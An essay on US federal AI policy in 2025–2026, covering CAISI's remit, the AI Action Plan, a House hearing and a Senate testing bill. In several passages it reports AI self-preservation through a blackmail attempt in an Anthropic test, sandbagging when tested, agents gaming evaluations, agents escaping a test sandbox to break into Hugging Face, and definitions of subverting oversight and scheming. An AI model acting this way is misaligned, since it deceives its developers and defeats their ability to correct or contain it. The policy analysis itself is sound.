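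Vance compared AI to the steam engine and warned that too much regulation could kill it, the Associated Press reported in *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025). The comparison gives his warning weaker support than it seems to, because the American steam industry survived the safety laws Congress passed in 1838 and 1852 after exploding boilers had killed many steamboat passengers.

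His better argument, which the White House later quoted in the plan, was that strict rules would "unfairly benefit incumbents". This is often true of regulation, since large companies can afford lawyers and auditors that startups can't. But it is a weak objection to the reporting rule that Trump had just revoked, because that rule applied mostly to models that only a few very rich companies could afford to train.

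Vance also refused to sign the summit's final statement, Deseret News (2025) reported, citing Reuters. Britain also declined to sign. The statement was not binding, so the refusal mattered mostly as a signal to other governments. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published by the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, welcomed the speech as a rejection of rules based on the precautionary principle. That principle holds that regulators should restrict a technology until someone shows that it is safe, which goes much further than Biden's order did.

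### The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that officials had used "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes the old institute as an office for understanding and defining AI's risks and offering guidance on reducing them. The new center would still look for dangers but pay more attention to AI's commercial potential.

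The clearest comparison is between the tasks in Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security and the six duties in the Commerce Department's statement:

| | AI Safety Institute, late 2024 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Role toward companies** | Main government contact; voluntary tests before release | The same |
| **Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons** | Yes | Yes, as examples of "demonstrable risks" |
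| **AI that acts maliciously by itself** | Yes | Only "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems |
| **AI that automates the development of dangerous models** | Yes | Not listed |
| **Foreign AI** | Not among the memorandum's testing tasks | Compare American and adversary systems and track the competition |
| **Work abroad** | Founded a network of similar institutes | Oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation and seek "US dominance" of standards |

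Tests for misuse continued, but the list no longer included the two tasks closest to loss of control. Lutnick did not forbid testing for these, since the words "such as" before the three examples allow for others. A tester who checks whether a model can break into a network may also notice the model lying about what it did.

But "demonstrable" is an awkward standard for loss of control. Testers can demonstrate that a model gives a novice useful help with a pathogen, but they can't demonstrate that one will permanently escape its developers unless it does. They can look for earlier signs, such as a model deliberately performing worse when it recognises a test, but an official who wanted to exclude this work could call it speculative.

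The last duty in the table is also odd for a testing body. A car safety laboratory would have trouble looking impartial if it also had to argue against foreign car safety rules.

The international network that the institute founded in November 2024 later dropped "safety" from its name. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, its members still work on how to measure what AI systems can do and have published shared practices for automated tests.

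### What companies and safety groups asked for

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what the action plan should include and received more than 10,000 comments. In its March 13 letter, OpenAI warned that the American lead over China was narrow and shrinking, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence. It asked for federal law to override state AI rules, the right to train models on copyrighted material, and faster construction of data centers and power plants. It also suggested that companies volunteering to work with the government should have a single point of contact, perhaps a redesigned AI Safety Institute. CAISI's role as industry's "primary point of contact" is similar to this proposal, though Biden had already given the institute a similar job.

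Anthropic wrote on March 6 that it expected AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. It mostly asked for security measures: more government testing of models for national security risks, tighter controls on chip exports, and help keeping spies out of the labs, including faster security clearances for lab staff. It also wanted 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027.

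The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Max Tegmark heads, addressed loss of control most directly. It asked for mandatory off-switches on advanced AI systems and a moratorium on systems that might escape human control, such as those that can improve or copy themselves.

| Request | Who asked | What the plan contains |
|---|---|---|
| Override state AI rules | OpenAI | A weaker measure: agencies may limit AI funding to states with restrictive rules |
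| Allow training on copyrighted material | OpenAI | Nothing |
| More testing for national security risks | Anthropic | Yes, with CAISI in the lead |
| Help against spies | Anthropic | Yes, through cooperation with companies, but nothing on clearances |
| Tighter export controls | Anthropic | Yes, including location checks on chips and controls on parts for chipmaking machines |
| More electricity | Both companies | Yes, without a target |
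| Off-switches and a moratorium | Future of Life Institute | Nothing |

The plan therefore matches the companies' requests on competition and security much more closely than the institute's requests on control. Its drafters had received a specific proposal about uncontrollable AI and left it out. The companies may not have persuaded anyone, though, because Trump had promised more power plants and fewer rules before they made their requests.

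### The plan and its three pillars

The White House published the plan on July 23, 2025, a day after the 180-day deadline. Three officials signed the introduction: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, the president's AI adviser; and Marco Rubio, the acting national security adviser. The law firm Steptoe notes that the plan is 28 pages long and heavily emphasizes national security.

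The AI Action Plan's first pillar is innovation, which covers cutting regulations, encouraging open-weight models, getting companies and agencies to use AI, and applying AI to science. The second is infrastructure, which covers faster permits for data centers, a bigger electric grid, American chip factories, and more electricians. The third is diplomacy and security, which covers selling complete packages of American AI to allies, keeping advanced chips from adversaries, and testing models for dangers.

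AGORA, a database of AI policies, classifies the 2025 AI Action Plan as applying mainly to the government rather than the private sector. The plan lets AI companies decide what to build, and the White House says its task is to create the conditions for "private-sector-led innovation".

The AI Action Plan opens by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance". This goal is broader than the one the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed in 2024. According to the White House, whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. On this view, a country could win by selling the most chips and software, whether or not it built AGI first. That is much closer to Trump's remarks about Stargate than to Aschenbrenner's forecast, in which a lead of a few months might be decisive.

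The AI Action Plan shared a few ideas with the advocates of a national project. It called for the Pentagon to sign agreements with cloud companies that would give it priority access to computing in a national emergency. This was weaker than the DX rating that the commission had asked for, since it would apply only during an emergency. The plan also called for intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier AI projects, and for standards for data centers that could withstand the most capable foreign attackers. But those data centers were for military and intelligence work, while the companies that train the leading models would get advice and cooperation.

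### What a search of the text finds

The plan does not use the terms "AGI", "artificial general intelligence", "superintelligence" or "loss of control". "Safety" appears only in the phrase "safety-critical", and "safe" only in a footnote that gives the full title of Biden's order.

The AI Action Plan uses the word "alignment" three times, never in the technical sense. It calls for CAISI to test Chinese models for alignment with the Communist Party's talking points, for officials to improve the alignment of spending on job training, and for allies to come into closer alignment with American export controls.

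The word "China" appears only twice, in the passage on testing Chinese models and in a comparison of the American and Chinese electric grids. A few other lines refer to Chinese influence or Chinese companies. The plan more often uses "adversaries", "competitors" or "rivals", which makes the race sound broader, though there is little doubt that these terms refer to China.

Word counts can mislead, because a serious policy on loss of control could use different terms. The introduction tells the government to prevent misuse and theft and to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". Loss of control might fit under that last phrase, but the phrase is broad enough to cover almost any risk. Three more specific passages come closer to addressing loss of control.

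### Research on interpretability, control and robustness

The White House acknowledges in the plan that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that experts often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer. It recommends research on how a model produces its outputs (interpretability), how to keep a model from doing harm even if it has the wrong goals (control), and how to keep a system working when someone feeds it misleading data (robustness). Control methods include the containment and monitoring on Aschenbrenner's list.

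Two of these subjects bear directly on loss of control, but the AI Action Plan gives a different reason for studying them, which is that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense and in other work "where lives are at stake". CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, summarises the passage the same way. The concern is unreliability, and the benefit is that the military could use AI more.

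A tool that can detect a hidden goal is useful whatever the reason for funding it, so the motive might make little difference in the laboratory, but it could matter a good deal afterwards. Suppose researchers develop a lie detector for models that catches 80% of lies. Someone worried about loss of control would want to know about the other 20% before trusting a more capable model, while an official who had paid for the tool to deploy AI faster might reasonably think it was good enough to begin deployment.

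The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research for the Pentagon, is to lead a program on all three subjects with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The White House science office is to give these subjects priority in a forthcoming national research plan. Several agencies and universities are to organize a hackathon in which outside researchers test AI systems for weaknesses. None of these measures has a budget or a deadline.

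### Evaluations of frontier models

Under the AI Action Plan, CAISI is to lead evaluations of the most powerful models for "national security risks", working with their developers and with agencies that have expertise in weapons and cyberattacks. The risks named in the plan mainly involve misuse, and include cyberattacks, new security vulnerabilities, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

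The Action Plan gives a sensible reason for testing American models. The United States is ahead, so its models show what adversaries will have soon. If the government learns that an American model can help design a pathogen, it has some time to prepare for a Chinese model that can do the same. But this reasoning treats American models mostly as a source of information about weapons that adversaries will have later.

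The difference is clearest in the next item, where CAISI is to check adversaries' systems for backdoors and "other malicious behavior". An American model could also behave well in tests and differently afterwards because it learned an unintended goal in training. Testers could use many of the same methods to look for both problems, but under the plan they are to look for hidden behavior only in adversaries' systems.

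The plan includes no extra money for CAISI, although it makes recruiting leading AI researchers a priority for agencies. The closest it comes to a deadline is a request, in a related section, that CAISI hold meetings on evaluation methods at least twice a year. The plan sets no consequences for a bad evaluation result, so a developer could still release the model.

The AI Action Plan proposes stricter rules for laboratories that order synthetic DNA than for companies that train AI models able to design it. Its biosecurity section would require every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and it calls for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation".

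The absence of any condition matters more because the plan supports open-weight models. The White House correctly argues that open models help startups, researchers and agencies with sensitive data. It also says that whether to release one is "fundamentally up to the developer". A company that discovers a dangerous flaw in a closed model can withdraw it, but nobody can withdraw an open model once thousands of people have downloaded the weights.

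### Incident response

The third passage is about responding to AI system failures. Its stated aim is to limit damage to critical services and infrastructure, so the concerns are unreliability and attacks by outsiders.

Under the plan, NIST and CAISI are to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries on standards, best practices and equipment for response teams. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, is to add AI to its instructions for handling incidents. The Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence are to encourage companies and agencies to share information about vulnerabilities. The plan again includes no funding or deadline for this work.

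In 2025, this looked like the least important of the three passages. A response team usually assumes it can isolate the faulty machine and restore it from a backup. That assumption fails if an AI agent has copied itself elsewhere or can read the team's messages, and the plan does not discuss either case.

### Two readings of the plan

On the more favorable reading, most of the safety work survived because officials had learned to describe it as national security. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards, said research on interpretability and control was "at the heart" of the plan and praised several of its measures for increasing oversight. When CAISI got its new name, MacKenzie described the change in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the same group, as a continuation of the institute's core mission with bipartisan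 support.

There is good evidence for this view. The plan gives CAISI work in testing, standards, data center security and incident response. It also includes tests for biological and cyber misuse, which were central to the old institute's work. The House Science Committee (2026), preparing for a hearing on the plan, noted that many of the 89 recommendations in an earlier House report on AI, including those on evaluations, align with it. If the administration had wanted to end safety testing, it could have closed the institute in January.

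Others thought the change of name showed a change of purpose. Carvao (2025), at Harvard's Kennedy School, argued three weeks before the plan came out that the government was turning from long-term risks and public accountability toward "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". On this reading, the plan's omissions matter more than what it kept. The plan covered models that people misuse, that adversaries sabotage or that fail unpredictably, but not a capable model that works well and pursues the wrong goal.

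The two readings are largely compatible because they are about different risks. The favorable reading is right about misuse, where the government kept the tests and the people who knew how to run them. It is weaker on loss of control, where it depends on one research program with no stated budget. Americans for Responsible Innovation called that program a major investment, which seems generous.

A supporter of the plan could still reply that if national security officials get access to models before release and hire good researchers, those researchers will find signs of deception whether or not their instructions mention "loss of control." By late 2026, there was enough of a record to check this claim.

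### What CAISI tested

CAISI's testing grew, and in May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers could measure what a model can do even on requests the public version would refuse. The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities and let experts from other agencies take part.

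OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements to fit the AI Action Plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The article describes the center's core work as largely unchanged. All five companies took part voluntarily.

The subjects that CAISI described in public were mostly competition and misuse. In a presentation in March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the center:

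- spreading AI through the American economy;
- shaping conditions abroad so that other countries adopt American AI;
- tracking the competition with China;
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI;
- protecting American AI from adversaries.

The list omits interpretability and control research, although the plan had named CAISI as a partner in DARPA's program. "Secure deployment" might include some work on control, but the list does not present control as a priority.

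The center's tests of foreign models fit the list well. NIST reports that CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026. In October Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the center. Their partnership dated from February 2025, before the center's name changed, and the work continued afterward. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 models on the questions. The best model answered roughly 67% correctly. Models often answered even when they had recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose.

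One line of research came closer to the problem of controlling AI. The website of NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) has a post about AI agents that cheat on evaluations. A model that gets a high score by working around the task has learned something its developers did not intend, and testers who miss this will misjudge what it can do.

The full name on that page is CAISI's second in 16 months. It follows a 2026 order requiring agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, for AI of any kind. The duties listed on the page match those of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

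### A center that agencies could ignore

CAISI's tests had little effect on what the government decided. The center had apparently tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models only days before the Commerce Department restricted them in 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concludes that the decision resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers in which the tests mattered little. Nobody in the government or at the companies had a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

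The center also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months. By November the head of NIST was acting director, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared that this would let political appointees alter or suppress findings. Others thought it might bring the center more attention and money.

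CAISI needed money. Congress gives it $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer also counts a federal technology loan, which brings CAISI's total for 2026 to about $15 million, and reports that the British institute has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. In their safety reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, OpenAI and Anthropic listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This is discouraging but not conclusive, because CAISI may have reported its findings in classified form.

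In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, Transformer reported, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The halt may have been only partial, since the center's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16. On November 24 the center also asked for public comment on a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise couldn't, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The center could still advise others on testing, but the public had mostly lost access to its results for American models.

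Some of the testing moved to agencies that publish even less. Under order 14409 of June 2026, national security agencies use a classified standard to measure models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) helps set that standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because no outsider can catch an error. Participating developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before the first release to selected partners. In August, the White House also finished a voluntary framework for testing models, but it had not released the framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

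Describing safety as national security probably protected the tests from people who disliked "AI safety", but it also gave officials a reason to keep the results secret. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, told the Associated Press that decisions of such public consequence needed a public explanation and weren't getting one. There are good reasons to classify instructions for a cyberattack, but it is harder to see why the public shouldn't know that a model had tried to deceive its testers.

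### Incident response reaches loss of control

The plan's vague item on incident response led to a NIST workshop in May 2026 that drew more than 400 participants. Some warned that agents might fail faster than people could react. In its report on the workshop, NIST proposed updating its main guide to computer security incidents, with one part on attacks against AI systems and possibly a second on misuse and malfunction, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. NIST also planned a separate document on highly capable agents that take unintended actions during training and testing.

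That document appeared in October 2026, after a year in which AI companies disclosed that their own models were involved in cyberattacks. CAISI wrote it with the NSA and CISA. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, it contains ten voluntary practices for cases in which agents act without instruction and undermine the controls that limit their task or "preserve human oversight". Under these practices, developers should watch for unexpected activity, shut down unwanted behavior, confirm that the agents are contained before letting them resume work, and notify the government.

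This is recognisably about loss of control, though it doesn't use the phrase. Unlike Biden's order and memorandum, it also makes a step conditional on control, because the agents stay off until someone has confirmed containment.

Companies can ignore the practices. The practices apply to training and evaluation, so they don't cover agents that customers are already using. They also start only after something has gone wrong, whereas Aschenbrenner wanted developers to be highly confident in their alignment methods before they built the next system. If a model were clever enough to hide its copies, its developers might wrongly confirm that they had contained it.

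Testing also lagged behind the development of agents. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluations, told the Associated Press that there was still no standard way to check whether an agent acts safely in the real world. A tester who checks only whether the agent booked the right flight won't notice a serious mistake it made in the process.

The supporters' reply to the critics was therefore partly right. Officials did address loss of control through national security and cybersecurity work, and NIST credits the plan for the October practices. But this happened 15 months later, after real incidents. The plan allowed officials to work on the problem but gave them no reason to start early and no power to make companies cooperate.

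That power would have to come from Congress. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported that Kratsios agreed at the January 2026 House hearing that CAISI would benefit from more resources, and that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who wants to establish the center in law, suggested close to $100 million a year. A bill in the House Science Committee that summer, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would have given the center a legal basis but only $20 million, because House rules capped what the committee could authorize. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the bill would let CAISI do roughly what it was already doing, "maybe a little bit better". Without a statute, a commerce secretary can rewrite the center's mandate with a press statement, as Lutnick did in June 2025.

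## June to December 2025: Congress takes up loss of control

On June 25, 2025, four weeks before the White House published its AI Action Plan, members of the House Select Committee on China spent much of a morning asking whether people would be able to control AGI. The committee had called the hearing to discuss competition with China, and its notice, *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025), described an "AI Arms Race". By the end of the year, two senators had proposed mandatory tests for loss of control, and Congress had passed a law requiring the Pentagon to plan for AGI.

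### The hearing on China

The House Select Committee on China heard three witnesses, according to the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy. Mark Beall, of the AI Policy Network, had helped start the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and Gladstone AI. Thomas Mahnken runs a defense think tank, the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments.

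Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* in his opening statement and described it as humans fighting "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control". He said that no AI, American or Chinese, should be released "until we know it is safe". He also warned that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI. He was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. He didn't say how anyone would check that alignment.

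Clark's main point, which he also made in his written testimony (Clark 2025, *Testimony of Jack Clark*), was that winning the race is "necessary but not sufficient". He repeated Anthropic's forecast that "powerful AI", which he compared to a country of geniuses in a data center, would arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. His evidence that control might fail came from Anthropic's own tests. The company had asked its most advanced model, Claude Opus 4, to act as an assistant at a fictional firm. The model could read emails implying that the firm would soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In some runs, it tried to blackmail him. Clark said models from every major lab behaved similarly in tests, though nobody had yet seen this in real use.

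He then told the committee, "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China." This makes loss of control a reason to beat China to AGI. His claim about China is reasonable, because American officials can't inspect Chinese labs. His claim that the US can manage the risk at home is much less certain, since he had just described an American model misbehaving and had shown only that its developer noticed.

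Beall distinguished the contest with China for money and military power from the race toward superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time" because the danger is that people lose control of the system, whoever builds it. He asked Congress for a classified program to measure the risks of loss of control and weaponization. He also wanted a narrow dialogue with Beijing about guardrails if uncontrollable systems seemed close and each side could verify what the other was doing.

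Beall supported the first race and wanted deregulation, faster construction and a more lethal military. He also argued that relative speed matters more than absolute speed, so the United States could exercise some caution at home if it slowed China down with export controls. This argument, like Aschenbrenner's case for a lead, works only if somebody chooses to use the extra time for safety.

Mahnken worried most that the country would move too slowly because it would tie itself "in knots worrying about all the things that could happen". He suspected that nobody in China was having a parallel conversation about risk. He was probably wrong, because the Communist Party document of July 2024 had already raised AI safety. But he didn't oppose all regulation. When Representative Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked what mistakes Congress might make, Mahnken named leaving everything to the free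 market first, then overregulation.

### Safety and speed

Representative Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said safety and speed seemed to conflict and asked how much safety would reduce speed. Mahnken agreed that too much emphasis on safety could slow the country down. Clark said he had not yet seen a tradeoff. He argued that carmakers had enlarged their market by competing on airbags and seat belts, and that American AI companies could do the same.

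The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because competition wasn't the only reason carmakers added safety features. Federal rules have required seat belts in new cars since 1968 and front airbags since the late 1990s. Buyers also reward safety they can judge. A customer will notice if a chatbot invents a court case, but can't tell whether a model is hiding a goal. Clark's claim is therefore quite plausible for unreliability but much less so for loss of control.

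Clark's answer to Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, also fits poorly with the idea that safety involves no trade-offs. Khanna asked whether some high-risk systems should face mandatory third-party checks. Clark said the question showed how difficult it was to weigh safety against moving quickly, and that it was "too early" because government and industry first had to agree on the tests. He hoped they would do so within a year. By his own forecast, that would leave Congress about six months to pass a law before powerful AI arrived.

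Other members fitted the danger into the race in different ways:

- **Ritchie Torres**, a New York Democrat, wanted to pursue AI dominance "with the fierce urgency of the Manhattan Project" and said the first country to reach superintelligence would probably set the rules for everyone else. Clark replied that the analogy fails in part, because private companies created the frontier of AI, but that the most powerful systems should be built in the United States under its security protection.
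- **Zach Nunn**, an Iowa Republican, called AI the Manhattan Project of his generation. He said "we are putting $500 billion" into it through Stargate, although that money was a private pledge.
- **Nathaniel Moran**, a Texas Republican, worried about AI that does its own research in ways people can't control. He asked for the red line that China must not cross. Beall said the danger starts when a system can build its own successors, and he wanted the US government to test for that. Moran agreed, and concluded that the country had to win.
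- **Jill Tokuda**, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether a loss of control by any country, "including our own", could create an independent AI that everyone would have to deal with.

Winning the race does not answer Tokuda's question, because if an American lab loses control first, an American lead would only make the accident happen sooner. She ran out of time and asked for written replies.

Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted something like a Geneva Convention for the most dangerous uses of AI. But he too insisted that the United States had to win first, because it would be hard to regulate AI if the country were behind. Mahnken thought any such agreement was a long way off.

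The commentator Peter Wildeford, quoted at length in thezvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions*, called the hearing "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history". That may well be right, although Congress had held few serious discussions of AGI. The select committee cannot write legislation, so any member who wanted to act had to do it elsewhere.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

On September 29, 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, answered Khanna's question differently by introducing S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would require companies to take part in government testing before releasing their largest models. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* contrasts this requirement with the voluntary commitments that companies had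 made until then.

The bill would work in four steps:

1. **A program.** Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program to run classified tests.
2. **A duty.** Developers of any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to participate. On request, they would hand over the code, training data, weights and details of the training.
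3. **A ban and a fine.** Nobody could deploy such a system without meeting that duty. Each day of violation would cost at least $1 million.
4. **A plan.** Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would recommend a permanent system of federal oversight to Congress, and then update it every year. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The Energy Department is a sensible place for classified tests because it runs the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos and other sites with secure computers and cleared staff. Beall had asked for almost the same program in June, though there is no evidence that the senators got the idea from him. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is the one Biden used in 2023. The Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed another law, so the department couldn't quickly cover a dangerous model trained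 with less computing power.

The bill's minimum fine of $1 million a day would come to $365 million over a full year, less than 3% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. A very rich company might consider paying that, although the bill sets no maximum.

The deployment ban depends only on whether a developer takes part in the tests, not on the results. If testers found that a model lied to its developers and tried to disable its off-switch, they would report it, and the company could still release the model. The senators went further than Biden's voluntary tests by making participation mandatory, but they stopped well short of Aschenbrenner's demand for high confidence before each step.

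The ban also covers only access "outside the custody of the developer". A company could therefore use an automated AI researcher inside its own data center without deploying it, which was the case that worried Moran and Beall most. Developers must participate in the program once they begin preparing a training run, so the program might still examine such a model, but it could not order the company to stop.

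### What would count as losing control

Hawley and Blumenthal define a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which an AI system does any of seven things:

- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming;
- deviates from rules that its designers or operators set;
- changes its operating rules or safety constraints without permission;
- operates beyond its intended scope;
- pursues goals its designers or operators didn't intend;
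- "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms";
- behaves unpredictably in some other way "so as to be harmful to humanity".

This definition is far broader than the usual meaning. A chatbot that answers in French after its operator told it to use English fits the first item, even though the operator can correct it in seconds. None of the first six items requires serious harm or an inability to regain control.

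A broad definition is fairly harmless in a research program and may help testers record small signs of trouble early. It would be a bad basis for a license, because practically every model would fail. The senators wanted the Energy Department's plan to recommend licensing requirements, so someone would have had to narrow the definition first.

They separately define "scheming behavior" as an AI system deceiving its designers or operators, for example by hiding its true capabilities. Testers would have to collect data on this behavior, which Biden's 2023 reporting rules had not required.

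### Nationalization as an option

The bill defines "artificial superintelligence" as a system that can work alone for long periods toward broad goals, matches or exceeds people in most fields, and could change itself in ways that might escape human control. The second criterion is close to the ordinary meaning of AGI. The third makes danger part of the definition, so a highly capable system that could not escape human control would not qualify.

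The program would have to develop options for oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", to prevent or manage superintelligence if it "seems likely to arise". This provision requires the program to study nationalization but gives the government no power to take over a company. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, so a president who wanted to seize an AI lab would probably need another law.

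Still, the senators had given a second reason the US might start a national AGI project. The US-China commission wanted one to beat China. Hawley and Blumenthal thought the government might have to take over because superintelligence was dangerous, and that it might use that control to prevent anyone from building it. Their bill doesn't mention China or a race, and it describes foreign adversaries as people who might weaponize an AI system.

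The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day the senators introduced it. A June 2026 copy of LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) still listed that referral as the latest action. The bill will die when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. A draft of a much larger AI bill from the Office of Senator Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, includes the same idea. Its sections on an obligation to participate and an evaluation program have the same headings as those in S. 2938.

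### The case against compulsory tests

Opponents of a bill like this can argue that companies already look for these dangers. Clark told Dunn he should not worry about the blackmail experiment, because AI companies do such research, publish it and increasingly work with CAISI. Existing law also gives companies a reason to be careful. A company whose agent breaks into a hospital's network can expect lawsuits and perhaps prosecution, even without a special law on AI.

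They also argue that rules would make the United States lose its lead. The Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a January 2026 memo attacking state AI laws, quotes Trump's view that AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that the vice president defended working with the companies rather than regulating them. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI official, said in September 2026 that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", as MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reported.

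Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a post on a personal blog, notes that the Hawley–Blumenthal bill provides no new money. It argues that compulsory disclosure backed by fines would be "a de facto regulatory scheme" and would certainly grow into active regulation. The prediction is fair, since the senators asked for a plan for permanent oversight within a year.

The argument from company testing is strongest for problems that a company discovers in time and has no reason to hide, as in the blackmail experiment. But the arrangement depends on every leading developer continuing to look for problems and publish what it finds. The tests can also go wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a closed test environment and broke into the AI library Hugging Face, according to Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*. The bill's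 deployment ban would not have prevented this, because OpenAI had not released the agents. Government testers might have seen the tendency earlier, or might have had the same accident.

Lawsuits work reasonably well for damage that a court can measure and a company can pay for, but they do little about an AI system that nobody can switch off.

If the United States were six months ahead of China, a two-week test would use up about 8% of that lead, and a six-month queue would use up all of it. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill sets no time limit on the tests and doesn't explain exactly what a company must do to "participate". An underfunded department could delay a release for months while lawyers argued about whether the company had complied. The department would also hold another copy of the weights that spies could steal. These are serious faults, but a budget, a deadline and good security would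 fix most of them.

Stanley's talk of disarmament fits a pause better than a test. On the day Stanley spoke, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause advanced AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Clark's company, had already written that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models".

### The Pentagon's steering committee

Only one of the year's three efforts became law, and it began as a separate Senate bill dated July 31, 2025. LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB2604* (2025) shows that the sponsors wanted an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". By December, when the House and Senate agreed on a defense bill, the proposed committee had become the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025). The committee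 provision is section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025.

The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are the co-chairs. The other members include the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau, four under secretaries, and the Pentagon's chief AI officer. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), Congress gives them these tasks:

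- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence";
- forecast the technologies that could lead to AGI, including AI agents and chips modelled on the brain;
- assess what adversaries might do with advanced AI, including whether they are pursuing AGI, and how to defend against it;
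- work out how advanced AI would affect military networks and commanders;
- develop a strategy for adopting it, with guardrails, resource needs and measurable goals.

Congress defined "innovation ecosystem" in this section but not AGI, so the committee preparing for AGI will have to define the term itself.

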